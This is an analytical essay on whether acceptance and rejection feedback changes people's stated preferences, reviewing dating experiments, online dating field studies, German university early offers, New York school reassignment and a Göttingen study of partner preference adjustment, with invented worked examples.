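If people had come to care more about the trait, we might expect their satisfaction to depend more on whether their partner had it. In the larger Reditry experiment, the correlation between satisfaction and the partner's Reditry was .47 after the strong version and .21 after the weak one. But satisfied people may simply have been more willing to say their partner had a trait they had learned to admire. In the youthfulness experiment, the association between satisfaction and the partner's youthfulness was about equally strong after both versions, although the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect quite a small difference.

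Some participants might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check, da Silva Frost excluded 17 people from the youthfulness experiment who had at least partly guessed its purpose, and found no sign that people who liked the study more had changed their ideals more. This makes deliberate cooperation less likely, but participants may have been reporting a rule that had earned them points rather than a desire for a youthful man. The rule was correct within the game because the researchers had decided which dates were good, so participants didn't learn how much they would enjoy a real evening with such a man.

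### From planned lessons to ordinary feedback

An outsider can therefore cause someone to state a criterion, either by misreporting their choice to them or by arranging what they experience. These experiments don't show that acceptance and rejection normally change people's criteria as much. A participant in DateFest sees a numerical score for each trait and immediately learns the result of every date, including the ones they declined. Nora sees only a few men, has to judge their patience herself, and never finds out how the dates she missed would have gone.

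The lesson in the game was also unusually clear. The gap between good and bad dates was 46 points larger in the strong version than in the weak one, and this difference moved the stated importance of youthfulness by 0.36 standard deviations. If the effect is roughly proportional, an ordinary run of dates that widened the gap by 10 points would move stated importance by about 0.08 standard deviations, too little to notice in one person's answers.

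That estimate could be far too low, because nobody in these experiments could reject a participant, and a rejection by someone Nora hoped to see again may matter much more to her than losing 10 points.

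## Feedback about acceptance, popularity and compatibility

Other researchers have staged the rejections that DateFest lacks, mostly to test a theory of self-esteem. The psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues proposed that self-esteem is a "sociometer", a gauge of how much other people accept us. Lee Kirkpatrick and Bruce Ellis added that people have separate gauges for different parts of life, including one for finding a partner. In their account, a romantic rejection lowers the reading on that gauge, and the person then aims lower. Penke and Denissen (2008) give the evolutionary reasoning that people who could track their own value as a partner could adjust their choices to it, and so avoid wasting time on people who would turn them down or settling for less than they could have had.

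But "aiming lower" after a rejection could mean that Nora lowers her ideal, her minimum standard or just her estimate of her chances. The theory is compatible with all three, so how to interpret each experiment depends largely on what it measured.

### Staged rejections

*The Mating Sociometer* (Kavanagh, Robins and Ellis, 2010) reports two studies, with 80 and 108 participants, in which attractive people of the opposite sex accepted or rejected each participant on the experimenters' instructions. Rejection lowered participants' mating aspirations relative to acceptance. Their aspirations for same-sex friendships didn't change, which makes a general bad mood an unlikely explanation. Changes in self-esteem accounted statistically for the effect, as sociometer theory predicts. But the experimenters randomised only acceptance and rejection, not self-esteem, so rejection could have lowered self-esteem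 and aspirations separately.

These aspirations may have been closer to expectations than to ideals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2015) credit the measure in *Heterosexual Rejection and Mate Choice* to Kavanagh's study. Participants answer questions about the person they liked best, including whether they could successfully date someone like that and how likely the person is to be interested in them. Someone who has just been rejected should score lower on these questions even if what she wants hasn't changed.

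In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 60 single Chinese students had three-minute conversations with members of the opposite sex and then named the one they would most like to date. The experimenter told a third of the students that only one person had chosen them, another third that seven people had, and the rest, the control group, that a technical error had spoiled the count. On a scale from 5 to 25, the rejected students' expectations were 4.2 points below the control group's and 3.1 points below the accepted group's. (The article labels these gaps as t values, but the figures it labels that way in its first experiment equal the differences between the group averages.) Acceptance did not raise expectations above the control group's.

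Expectations therefore fell, but the experiment did not measure ideals or minimum standards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rejected people go on to choose partners who are easier to get, but the rejected students in their data were less willing to get to know anyone, including people they had not yet met. PsyPost's *Rethinking the rebound* (2015) describes a similar result, in which women rejected by an attractive man kept their distance from an unattractive man who accepted them. People may respond to rejection by withdrawing for a while, which in practice makes them more selective.

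Reeve, Kelly and Welling came closer to measuring what people want. In their study, described in *Rejection has a ‘direct and fast’ influence on what we desire* (Dolan, 2017), 66 female students wrote online dating profiles. The researchers told some that every man who had viewed their profile had rated it very low, told others that every man had rated it very high, and gave the rest no feedback. Nobody had actually seen the profiles. The rejected women then rated desirable traits in a partner, such as good looks and similar interests, as less important than the other two groups did.

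Lisa Welling, one of the researchers, takes this to mean that the rejected women had become less fussy. That follows only if they used the importance ratings to report minimum standards, which they may well have done, and not if the ratings are weights. If Nora's weights of 3 and 1 both halved, Marcus's total would fall from 28 to 14 and Daniel's from 24 to 12. She would still prefer Marcus, and she would have more reason to stay single, because either man would be worth less to her. Welling's own summary of how such women think, "we'll take what we can get", describes strategic adjustment better than a change in taste.

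A ranking like Nora's would not show such a general fall, so these experiments do little to explain why patience overtook looks on her list.

The samples are also small. With 20 people in each group, Zhang and colleagues' experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true difference was about 0.9 standard deviations. With three equal groups of 22, Reeve's team would have needed a true difference nearly as large. Even if Kavanagh and colleagues had split their participants into just two equal groups, the true difference would have had to be about 0.6 standard deviations in the first study and 0.5 in the second. Small studies tend to reach statistical significance only when they overestimate an effect, so the true effects of rejection are probably smaller than reported. The small samples also mean that the lack of an effect of acceptance is weak evidence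 that acceptance does nothing.

The studies also disagree about whether feedback changes how desirable people think they are. *Don't Trust the Competition* (Bradshaw, 2017) contrasts Zhang and colleagues' results with two experiments by Pass and colleagues, in which a computer gave people false scores for their value as a partner. Bad scores lowered people's self-esteem but did not change how they rated their own desirability. Zhang and colleagues' students did lower their opinion of themselves, perhaps because the feedback seemed to come from people they had just met. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence in their analysis that this lower opinion explains the students' lower expectations, but they claim in their discussion that it explains the effect completely.

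### Six months of real rejections

Charlot, Balzarini and Campbell studied real-life rejections rather than staged ones. According to Dolan (2020), in *Study finds rejected advances — but not accepted ones — influence our romantic standards*, they recruited 425 single people aged 16 to 73, surveyed them every month for six months, and analysed the 208 who stayed single throughout. Those who reported more rejections tended to lower their ideals, become more willing to accept someone who fell short of those ideals, and think less of themselves as partners, while acceptances made no detectable difference.

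This is better evidence about stated preferences than the laboratory studies provide, because the researchers asked about ideals and flexibility separately and found that both had changed. But they couldn't assign rejections at random, so something else may explain the association. Losing a job, for example, could make someone both less attractive to others and less demanding. Lowering one's standards could also lead to more rejections, because it leaves more people to approach, and people who approach more people usually get rejected more often.

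Regression to the mean could also contribute. In a confident month, Nora might report unusually high ideals and write to several men far more popular than she is. They turn her down, and by the next survey her ideals are back to normal. Her ideals would seem to have fallen because of the rejections, but they would have fallen anyway.

The result for acceptance is particularly hard to interpret because the analysis excluded everyone who found a partner. The remaining acceptances had not led to a relationship by the end of the study. They may not have changed people's ideals, even if acceptances that led to a relationship would have raised them. People's ideals also tend to move towards a partner's traits once they are in a relationship, which is a separate effect. Charlot also points out that the surveys covered only people whom the participants had approached, so someone who had turned down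 ten admirers that month would look the same as someone who had none.

### Learning how popular one is

Shi, Huang and Ramaprasad (2025), in *Popularity Feedback and Adaptation Strategies in Online Dating*, ran two field experiments that randomised feedback among people looking for a partner on a dating service. In the first, users learned how popular they were compared with other users. Those who learned that they were unpopular became less selective and edited their profiles more, while those who learned that they were popular did the opposite. In the second experiment, users learned only their absolute popularity, and neither behaviour changed significantly.

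Shi and colleagues conclude that comparison with other people drives the changes. The comparison could affect people's pride, but they could also simply be using it to estimate their chances. If the service tells Nora that 14 men liked her profile last month, she can't tell whether that is good or bad. If it tells her that most women received more likes, she learns something about her chances that gives her a reason to widen her search. Both explanations predict that only relative popularity matters. Also, a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the two effects differ. The researchers would have to compare the effects directly.

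Men made most of the changes, while women showed little strategic response. This may be because men have more to gain from adjusting. On the American dating app studied in Bojd and Yoganarasimhan's *Star-Cursed Lovers* (2021), men started 76% of conversations, and their opening messages got a reply 5% of the time, compared with 20% for women's. Women may also already know roughly how popular they are from the messages they receive, so a score would teach them less.

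The women's persistence fits poorly with Reeve's experiment, in which women changed their ratings after one false report. But those women only had to change a number on a questionnaire and had nothing to lose by answering inaccurately, whereas women on the service would have had to pursue different men. The smaller study may also have been wrong about the size of the effect.

How selective people are depends on their chances of being accepted as well as on their tastes. To detect a change in taste, the researchers would have to ask users whom they would choose if everyone were sure to say yes.

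### Ranking popular people lower

Bojd and Yoganarasimhan tried to separate what people want from what they think they can get, using 94,386 rounds of a matching game that the app's users played in 2014 and 2015. Each round works as follows:

1. Four men and four women see one another's profiles, including a popularity rating of one to three stars.
2. Each player has 90 seconds to rank the four people of the opposite sex.
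3. The app pairs the players so that no man and woman would both prefer each other to the partners they got.
4. Partners can then send each other messages.

In this kind of matching, people can usually afford to rank their favourite first, because if they miss out they still have a chance with their second choice. But the app can't make anyone talk. Only about one pair in nine exchanged even a first message. A player may therefore prefer to avoid a match that will end in silence, and Bojd and Yoganarasimhan describe the trade-off with a formula:

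value of a match = (chance of a conversation × its value) − (chance of rejection × its cost)

In an invented example, Nora values a conversation with a three-star man at 8, a conversation with a two-star man at 6, and a rejection at −2. She thinks the three-star man has a 30% chance of talking to her and the two-star man a 50% chance. The expected value of approaching the three-star man is (0.3 × 8) − (0.7 × 2) = 1, and for the two-star man it is (0.5 × 6) − (0.5 × 2) = 2, so she ranks the two-star man higher. If both men then wrote to her, she would no longer risk rejection and would rather answer the three-star man.

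Users with three stars received better rankings overall, but they were also better-looking. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared the rankings that the same person received with different numbers of stars, using the 3,494 people whose star ratings changed. A person's odds of a better ranking were about 5% lower with three stars than with two. Yet when the same person sent a first message, the odds of a reply were about 50% higher with three stars. If people liked popular users less, they should also have replied to them less.

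Rankings drop by only about 0.03 of a place on a list of four, and noise could account for some of that. The app awards stars for past rankings, so a person tends to gain a third star just after a lucky run. For example, a woman's rankings might average 2.9 out of 4 in the long run, whatever her stars. If a run of 3.2s while she has two stars lifts her overall average above 3, she gains a third. Her rankings then return to 2.9, and the star seems to have lowered them by 0.3. Replies don't affect the stars, so the reply result doesn't have this problem, and that difference alone could make the two results look different.

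Bojd and Yoganarasimhan also found that the lower rankings for three-star users came mainly from players who had previously had few successful conversations. Players with more success ranked three-star users higher than two-star ones. This difference is harder to explain by a lucky run, which should distort both groups' rankings about equally. It therefore supports strategic adjustment. It also suggests that a history of rejection makes people rank popular users lower without liking them less, although the unsuccessful players surely differed from the successful ones in other ways.

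These players' fear of rejection seems to have been unfounded, since Bojd and Yoganarasimhan found no sign that three-star users were less responsive after a match. First messages fit the theory less well, because people sent more of them to partners with three stars than to partners with two, even though the sender risks being ignored. Bojd and Yoganarasimhan suggest that attraction sometimes outweighs the fear of rejection.

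People on other services have also responded to information about their chances. When one platform disclosed how much demand there was for each user, people sent fewer requests to the most popular users (University of Miami, 2022). In *Your Preference or Mine?*, a field experiment, Shi and Zhang (2019) found that users who could see candidates' preferences contacted people who might prefer them, even when those people were less desirable.

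This kind of adjustment could reorder Nora's list, unlike a general fall in standards. If she wants to avoid rejection, it makes sense for her to lower the criteria she shares with most other women, because men who meet those criteria have the most choice. Good looks are a much more obvious candidate than patience. The change from January to June is therefore roughly what we would expect if she were adjusting strategically, but an adaptive preference would produce the same list.

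### Telling poor matches that they are good ones

Feedback can also concern how well two people suit each other. Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, described a test of such feedback in a 2014 blog post, "We Experiment on Human Beings!" The site calculates a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to many questions. It told some pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%, and some with a true score of 90% that it was 30%. The table shows how often a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages.

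| | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True score 30% | 10% | 17% |
| True score 90% | 16% | 20% |

Among poor matches, the false score raised the rate by 7 percentage points. A true score of 90% added about as much when the site told both kinds of pair that their score was 30%. The difference between 10% and 17% is safer to rely on than the one between 17% and 20%, because a test would need about 370 first messages in each group to detect it reliably, rather than about 2,600.

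The match score gave users information, albeit false. A user who trusts OkCupid has reason to think that a 90% match is worth a second message after a dull first one, and that the other person, who sees the same score, will probably answer. Users may therefore have kept writing without liking each other more because of the score. The score also affected who sent a first message, so the groups in the table may contain different kinds of people. And exchanging four messages doesn't show that a relationship formed or that anyone's criteria changed. Someone could enjoy talking to a supposed 90% match and still describe their ideal partner as before.

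### Why exposure has to stay constant

People also become choosier as they look through profiles, whatever feedback they receive. Across the three studies in *A rejection mind-set* (Pronk and Denissen, 2020), the chance of accepting a potential partner fell by 27% on average between the first profile and the last. Participants became less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about their own success. According to sociometer theory, this pessimism should have made them less choosy, but they rejected more people.

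A decline in acceptance over an evening can reverse the apparent effect of feedback. Suppose Nora accepts 40% of the men she sees at the start of an evening and, with no feedback, would accept about 29% by the end. Halfway through, the service tells her that she is less popular than most women, and as a result she accepts 34% by the end. Comparing her acceptance rates before and after the feedback would suggest that it made her more selective, even though she would have accepted fewer men without it.

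A randomly chosen control group solves this problem only if both groups see the same number of profiles, and feedback may change how many profiles people view. In *Pragmatic Men, Romantic Women?*, an earlier report on the experiment with relative popularity, Shi and Huang (2019) found that men put in more effort after good news and women put in less after bad news. If effort includes looking at more profiles, men who were told they were popular would have become more selective partly because they had seen more women. To rule this out, researchers could show both groups the same profiles in the same order and compare only their first twenty decisions after the feedback.

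## Early offers in university admissions

German university admissions avoid two of the problems with dating services. Applicants can't add programmes once offers begin, so feedback doesn't change which options they look at. Universities also can't withdraw an offer, so a student who has one risks nothing by waiting for a better one. Because many offers arrive weeks before students have to commit to a ranking, economists can check whether an offer changes how a student ranks the programme that made it.

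### A procedure for people who know what they want

Many admissions systems use deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Students rank programmes, programmes rank applicants, and a computer works through these steps:

1. Each programme offers its places to the applicants it ranks highest.
2. Each student with several offers keeps the one highest on their list and rejects the rest.
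3. Programmes offer the rejected places to the next applicants in their rankings.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nobody rejects an offer.

Acceptance is "deferred" because students hold an offer without finally accepting it until the end, and can exchange it for a better one before then. In another version, students apply to programmes in order of preference and programmes hold or reject them. That version is strategy-proof, which means a student can never get a better place by misreporting their preferences.

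Economists who design admissions systems usually assume that students know their preferences from the start and keep them throughout. If so, the order in which offers arrive shouldn't matter. Suppose a student, Mia, prefers Bonn to Kiel and both will admit her. She should choose Bonn whether Kiel's offer arrives in July or in August.

For oversubscribed programmes in subjects such as law and psychology, Germany runs the early rounds in real time:

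- **Until 15 July**, students apply to up to 12 programmes, and a national clearinghouse records an initial ranking for each student.
- **From 16 July to 18 August**, programmes send out "early offers". Students can accept one and leave, or hold as many as they like and change their rankings.
- **From 19 to 29 August**, a computer completes the procedure using the final rankings. Students keep their favourite early offer unless a programme they ranked higher admits them.

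### The effect of an early offer

Grenet, He and Kübler (2022) analysed winter 2015–16 admissions in *Preference Discovery in University Admissions*, first circulated as *Decentralizing Centralized Matching Markets* (2021). They followed 21,711 students who accepted an offer and had at least two feasible programmes, meaning ones that would have admitted them if they had stayed to the end. On average, a student accepted a feasible programme with a probability of 0.385. An early offer raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, or by 11.8 points if it was the student's first. A first early offer had about the same effect on acceptance as the programme being 79 kilometres closer to the student's home.

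This comparison works only if early offers don't come from programmes that students already preferred. According to the clearinghouse, the timing of offers depends on factors such as an admissions office's staffing and the number of incomplete applications. The earliest offers came from slightly less desirable programmes, which would make the effect harder to find. Grenet and colleagues also compared programmes within each student's list and adjusted for each programme's general popularity.

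Programmes that later made early offers ranked no higher than others on students' initial lists, but higher on their final ones. The initial lists are an imperfect record of preferences, because the clearinghouse orders programmes by when applications arrive unless students change the order. But the results were very similar among students who had reordered their lists before any offers arrived.

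Noise in the initial lists can't easily explain the change either. Students' tendency to rank nearby programmes higher was about 1.7 times as strong in the final lists as in July, as we would expect if they ranked more carefully, or knew more, the second time. But less noise alone would only strengthen existing preferences, and the July lists showed no preference for programmes that later made early offers.

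Early offers also go to the applicants a programme ranks highest, who may suit it better. Grenet and colleagues therefore compared students just above and just below the cut-off for an early offer, and found an effect of 8 to 9 points. Rosmer (2024), in *A Comment on "Preference Discovery in University Admissions"*, reproduced the main results with the original software, then again in a different programming language after rebuilding the dataset from scratch. As robustness checks, Rosmer tested the timing assumption with new data and tried different standard errors and another statistical model. The reproduction makes it unlikely that a coding error explains the results, but it doesn't show why early offers matter.

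### Explanations the researchers tested

Students might like a programme more because it ranks them highly. But in the German procedure they can see how each programme ranks them, and the effect of an early offer barely changed when Grenet and colleagues adjusted for that ranking.

Students waited about nine days on average before accepting an offer. Offers peaked on Fridays, while students accepted mostly on Mondays and Tuesdays. This timing rules out a purely impulsive reaction, such as grabbing the first offer out of relief at having a place, but a lasting good feeling about the programme could still have influenced them.

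Pessimism about later offers is harder to exclude. Grenet and colleagues point out that 65% of the students could have had an offer from a programme they had initially ranked above the one that made their first early offer. Pessimism would therefore often have been mistaken, but it could still have influenced students' choices. The stronger evidence against it is that the effect stayed about the same after adjusting for each student's chances of a later offer, which students could estimate from information on the clearinghouse's website.

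Practical reasons to settle early, such as a head start in finding somewhere to live, may not explain the effect, because it was similar among students who had applied only to universities in their home town, many of whom could live with their parents. A dislike of having a computer assign places would not explain why the first early offer had a larger effect than later ones. Some students may have this dislike, but nearly half stayed for the computerised stage.

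### How an offer makes research worthwhile

Grenet and colleagues think offers lead students to find out more about the universities that made them. They surveyed applicants through the clearinghouse's website and received about 9,000 responses. Among those who had applied to more than one programme, 30% said they had no clear ranking when they applied because they still needed information. Of those who had also received an offer, 61% spent more time researching universities that had made them an offer than ones that hadn't, and 10% spent less.

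The researchers' model explains why. Finding out how good a university is takes effort, and Mia wastes that effort if the university then rejects her. In an invented example, she already holds an offer from Bonn, which is worth 7 to her. Kiel is worth either 3 or 9, with equal probability, so its expected value is 6. Finding out which would cost her 0.6. If Kiel turns out to be worth 9, she gains 2 by choosing it over Bonn:

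expected gain from research = chance of Kiel's offer × 1/2 × (9 − 7) = chance of Kiel's offer

If Mia thinks Kiel has a 50% chance of admitting her, the expected gain from researching it is 0.5, so she doesn't do the research and ranks Bonn first. Once Kiel makes her an offer, the expected gain rises to 1 and she does the research. There is a 50% chance that she will find Kiel is worth 9 and accept. The offer has raised the probability that she chooses Kiel from 0 to 1/2, but it hasn't changed how much she would enjoy studying there.

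Learning can also make a student less likely to accept an early offer. If Bonn were worth only 5, Mia would rank Kiel first without doing any research. An offer from Kiel would again make research worthwhile, and half the time she would discover that Kiel is worth 3 and choose Bonn. Grenet and colleagues give a different example of the same effect. Their model can therefore explain the positive effect they found, but it would also have been compatible with a negative one.

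To explain why the first early offer has a larger effect, the model needs a further assumption, that students act after each offer as if no more early offers were coming. Patient students would wait for all their early offers before deciding what to research, so the order of the offers wouldn't matter. Grenet and colleagues justify the assumption partly by pointing to the larger effect of first offers, so that effect isn't independent evidence for their model.

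### Learning, attachment and fear of disappointment

Grenet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an endowment effect, in which people value something more because they already have it. They argue, however, that their model explains the results without one. Learning and attachment to an offer are therefore both possible explanations.

The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Of the respondents who had offers and had changed their rankings, 30% agreed that early offers had changed their perception of the universities. They may have read about Kiel and found that it had a good law faculty, or they may have imagined living there and grown fond of it. The 61% figure also fits both explanations, because a student who is already attached to Kiel will probably spend more time reading about it too.

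The effect of an early offer was similar for students who applied only to universities in their home town, which is a problem for the learning account. These students presumably knew those universities better than students from elsewhere did, so they should have learned less from an offer. This is only weak evidence for attachment, because people don't learn much about a university's economics degree by growing up nearby, and these students made up only 11.3% of the sample.

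A third explanation is that students want to avoid disappointment. Suppose Mia also has a 30% chance of a place in Munich, which is worth 10 to her. If she ranks Munich first and keeps Bonn as a fallback, her expected value is (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 7) = 7.9, compared with 7 if she ranks Bonn first. But if she ranks Munich first, she will get her hopes up and have a 70% chance of being disappointed. If the prospect of disappointment lowers her expected value by more than 0.9, she is better off ranking Bonn first, although she would rather go to Munich.

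With this kind of loss aversion, people judge an outcome against what they expected. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (Meisner and von Wangenheim, 2022) showed that a loss-averse student can do best by submitting an untruthful ranking, even when the procedure is strategy-proof. Students who are more loss-averse or less confident than their peers then end up with worse places. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) also proposed that such loss aversion may help explain rankings that look like plain mistakes.

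The reasoning behind both explanations also applies to German early offers, although neither was designed for them. Before Bonn's offer arrives, Mia risks disappointment whichever university she ranks first. Afterwards, she can avoid that risk only by ranking Bonn first. Moving Bonn to the top would be strategic adjustment, since she still prefers Munich. The table shows how the three explanations differ.

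| | Learning | Attachment | Fear of disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a programme after its offer | Rises for some students and falls for others | Usually rises | Stays the same |
| Offer from a programme the student knows well | Little effect | Usual effect | Usual effect |
| Choice when both programmes have made offers | Depends on what the student found out | Favours the offer held longer | Doesn't depend on which came first |

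Fear of disappointment does not easily explain why the first early offer has a larger effect than later ones, because later early offers are just as safe. However, some students may have accepted the first offer before a second arrived, and the average gap between the two was about five days. Students with better school-leaving grades responded less to their first early offer. Both the learning model and fear of disappointment can explain this, since these students were more likely to expect an offer anyway.

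To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could ask students before and after each offer how much they would like each programme if every programme had admitted them. Fear of disappointment shouldn't affect those answers. Attachment should raise students' average opinion of the programmes that made offers, whereas learning should do so only if students had underrated those programmes. To check whether they had, researchers could give a random half of the students detailed information about the programmes before any offers arrive.

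Grenet and colleagues' survey came close to this. It asked students with offers whether they now thought better of those universities, worse of them, better of some and worse of others, or hadn't changed their minds. The researchers don't give the answers when they describe their results. Even retrospective answers would be more informative than knowing only that offers changed students' perceptions in some way.

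### Families who reapplied in New York

Narita (2015), in *Match or Mismatch*, studied what families wanted after a match. For the 2004–5 school year, 91,289 applicants ranked up to 12 of New York City's more than 700 high school programmes, and a strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance assigned them places. A few months later, applicants could ask to switch to one of up to three other schools without risking the place they had. About 7% did, and 71% of those asked for a school they had originally ranked below their assigned one or had not ranked at all.

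About four fifths of these reversals came from families who had not filled their first list. Narita argues that only a real change in what they wanted can explain such reversals, because a family that already preferred the other school could have ranked it higher. Loss aversion weakens this argument. A family might leave an ambitious choice off its list in December to avoid disappointment, then ask for it in April, when it already has a place at another school.

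Most families don't seem to have done this. The schools they asked for the second time were more than 20% closer to home than the ones on their first lists, and academically no worse. The vast majority said they were reapplying because of new information about schools or their own preferences. Many hadn't realised how far away their assigned school was or how unpleasant the journey would be. They may have chosen their reasons to persuade the officials deciding their case, but as Narita notes, a house move or a mistake on the form would have sounded more legitimate.

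These families chose to reapply, so we can't infer from them how often other families changed their minds. Only about 2.5% of families given their first choice asked to switch, but most of those given a lower choice didn't ask either. The families who kept a lower choice may have come to prefer their assigned school, or they may have found it too much trouble to fill in a paper form and take it to a school counsellor.

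Narita used the tie-breaking lotteries to separate these possibilities. Because chance partly decided who got their first choice, lucky and unlucky families should have changed their minds about equally often. If so few lucky families wanted to switch, changed preferences can't be the main reason so many unlucky ones stayed. Using a model, Narita estimates that 30–40% of families would have reapplied if doing so had been no burden. That estimate depends on assumptions about how families' preferences vary and how they judge their chances, so it is much less certain than the 7% who did reapply.

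In the model, families also appear to have come to like their assigned school more. Part of the evidence is that about 40% of those who reapplied listed fewer than three alternatives. Narita infers that they preferred their assigned school to every school they left out, although some parents may have listed only the one school they really wanted. The lotteries help to show that being assigned a school caused families to like it more, but not how. As Narita acknowledges, families may have learned more about the assigned school than about others, or become attached to it. The German study does not distinguish between these explanations either.

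### Changing when students have to rank

Other admissions systems also let applicants revise their choices after feedback. *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* (Pereyra, Chen and Zhu, 2025) compares several. Applicants in Brazil have five days and see each university's current cut-off. Those in Inner Mongolia have 11 hours and can also see where they rank among the applicants to their first choice. Neither a cut-off nor a provisional rank guarantees a place, so an applicant who switches may only be reacting to her chances of admission. The German data are more useful for studying preferences because an early offer is secure.

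"Sequential College Admission Mechanisms and Off-Platform Options" (De Groote, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) considers admissions in which students can also find places outside the official procedure. This matters for Grenet and colleagues' estimates, which cover only students who accepted an offer through the German clearinghouse. Fewer than half of the applicants to standard programmes did so. "Deferred Acceptance with News Utility" (Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, 2026) studies deferred acceptance among people who feel good or bad about news that changes their expectations. An early offer is such news, and could affect a student's ranking before they have learned anything about the university.

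Grenet and colleagues propose keeping early offers but sending them all on the same day, so that students can compare them before deciding which universities to research. In their simulations, this change made 72.2% of students better off and 20.8% worse off than ordinary deferred acceptance, in which students submit rankings before receiving any offers. Compared with the current German procedure, it made 41.7% better off and 37.1% worse off.

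The simulations assume that students discover the true value of half the programmes they applied to, and that early offers affect which half. Their estimate of the reform's benefit therefore depends on learning being the right explanation. If students instead grow attached to whichever programme admits them, a common date would remove the advantage of being first, but programmes that make early offers would keep an advantage over those that admit students later. A student's July ranking might then indicate where they would be happy better than their August ranking does, at least for universities they already knew well.

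## Studies that follow people from stated criteria to actual partners

A new relationship, like an early offer from a university, gives a person an option they can count on, at least for now, and a reason to learn more about it. To find out whether it also changes what people say they want, psychologists have to question people while they are single and again after some have found partners. *Predictive Validity and Adjustment of Ideal Partner Preferences* (Gerlach, Arslan and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the largest studies of this kind.

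### Five months in Göttingen

In the Göttingen study, 1,543 single people answered an online survey in German, and 995 of them answered another one five months later. The analysis covers 763 people, all aged 18 to 40 and most of them students. Both times, they rated from 1 to 7 how important 20 traits were in an ideal partner. The researchers combined the traits into four groups: warmth, attractiveness, status, and confidence and humour.

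By the second survey, 258 people were in some kind of relationship. Of these, 139 called it committed, 78 called it an affair that might have a future, and 41 called it an affair without one. All but one of the 258 rated their new partner on the same 20 traits.

Preferences were more stable among people who were still single than among those in a relationship, with retest correlations averaging .69 and .57 respectively (p = .005 for the difference).

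To see whether people had moved towards their new partners, Gerlach and colleagues calculated an adjustment index:

adjustment = (first preference − second preference) / (first preference − partner's rated trait)

Suppose Nora gives attractiveness a 6 in January, rates Daniel's looks at 4, and gives attractiveness a 5 in June. Her index is (6 − 5) / (6 − 4) = 0.5, because her stated preference moved halfway toward her rating of Daniel. If she had raised it to 7, the index would be −0.5, because it would have moved away from that rating.

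| | Retest correlation, still single | Retest correlation, in a relationship | Gap closed when partner fell short | Gap closed when partner exceeded the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | .60 | .50 | 25% | 26% |
| Attractiveness | .72 | .60 | 46% | −27% |
| Status | .76 | .67 | 36% | −8% |
| Confidence and humour | .64 | .48 | 49% | 12% |
| Average | .69 | .57 | 39% | 1% |

On average, people closed 39% of the gap when their partner fell short of their first answer and 1% when their partner exceeded it.

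These percentages are rough because the index becomes very large when the gap is small. If Nora's first rating were 5.2, Daniel's looks 5.0 and her second rating 4.6, she would appear to have closed 300% of the gap. The researchers repeated their analysis without the most extreme 5% of values at each end, which gives the figures in the table. With those values included, the averages are 59% and −17%. The researchers had registered their prediction about stability in advance, but their analysis of adjustment was exploratory.

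The gap is a little odd as a measure, because it compares how important a trait is to someone with how much of it their partner has. Someone who rates the importance of looks at 6 might not be disappointed by a partner whose looks are rated 5. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledge that a person might give attractiveness less weight than before while still wanting a very attractive partner just as much.

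### How noise can look like adjustment

Regression to the mean can produce a positive adjustment index even if nobody adjusts. If a woman's first rating of attractiveness is 1 standard deviation above average, the retest correlation is .69, and ratings don't change systematically, we should expect her second rating to be 0.69 standard deviations above average. If she met a man of average looks between the two ratings, the gap between her first rating and his looks was 1 and her rating fell by 0.31, so she seems to have adjusted 31% of the way towards him, even though she would have given the same second rating if she had never met him.

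That is uncomfortably close to 39%. But regression should also affect people who start below average. A woman who starts 1 standard deviation below average and meets the same man should rise by 0.31, so she too would seem to have closed 31% of the gap. Regression alone therefore does not easily explain why people adjusted so much more to partners who fell short of their ideals than to partners who exceeded them.

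Something else must have pushed ratings down. It could have been the disappointing partners, but ratings also fell across the whole sample, most of whom were still single, with the average for attractiveness dropping from 5.26 to 4.97. A general fall adds to regression to the mean for people who start high and cancels it for people who start low. Suppose nobody adjusts to a partner, attractiveness ratings fall as they did in the whole sample, and the retest correlation is .72, as it was for single people. Someone who starts 1 standard deviation above average, at 6.16, would then give about 5.57 at retest, and someone who starts 1 standard deviation below, at 4.36, would give about 4.37. If both have partners of average attractiveness for this study (5.46), their indices are 85% and 1%.

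These people are invented, and the 85% is high partly because the first person's partner falls only slightly short. But the example shows that noise and a general fall can together produce a lopsided result without any adjustment.

Gerlach and colleagues checked for a general fall in ratings by comparing people in relationships with people who had stayed single. Single people's ratings fell for every group of traits except status, perhaps because some of them had decided they were asking for too much. People whose partners fell short of their stated criteria lowered their ratings more than single people did for all four groups of traits, a difference that a general fall alone can't explain.

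The lopsided index is therefore evidence that regression to the mean is not the whole explanation, and the comparison with single people is evidence that a general fall in ratings isn't either. But neither result rules out a combination of the two. A partner is more likely to fall short of a high first rating than a low one, so people with disappointing partners will tend to have started with higher ratings than single people, and their ratings should regress further.

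A better control group would be people who gave the same first answers but stayed single. Suppose Nora and another woman, Priya, both rate attractiveness at 6.2 in January. Nora meets a man who falls short and Priya meets nobody. If people like Priya average 5.6 in June and people like Nora average 5.3, then 0.6 of Nora's expected fall of 0.9 would have happened anyway, and only the other 0.3 could be due to her partner. Even 0.3 might overstate his effect because, as Gerlach and colleagues note, flexible people may find partners more easily, and matching on first answers would not remove that difference.

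The lower retest correlation among people in relationships also suggests that some of them adjusted, because a fall in ratings that everyone shares doesn't change a correlation, and there is no obvious reason why their answers should be noisier. If people move towards their partners, their second ratings should also match their partners' traits better than their first ratings did. The correlation between ratings and partners' traits rose from .14 to .38 for warmth and from .35 to .44 for confidence and humour. It rose only from .22 to .28 for status, and was .23 both times for attractiveness.

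The adjustment account doesn't easily explain why this correlation didn't move, since attractiveness has the most lopsided index in the table. The rise for warmth looks more like adjustment, but people gave their second ratings in the same survey as their partner ratings. Someone newly in love may say that warmth matters enormously and that their partner has plenty of it, without any lasting change in what they want. People probably do adjust somewhat to new partners, but 39% is likely well above the true figure.

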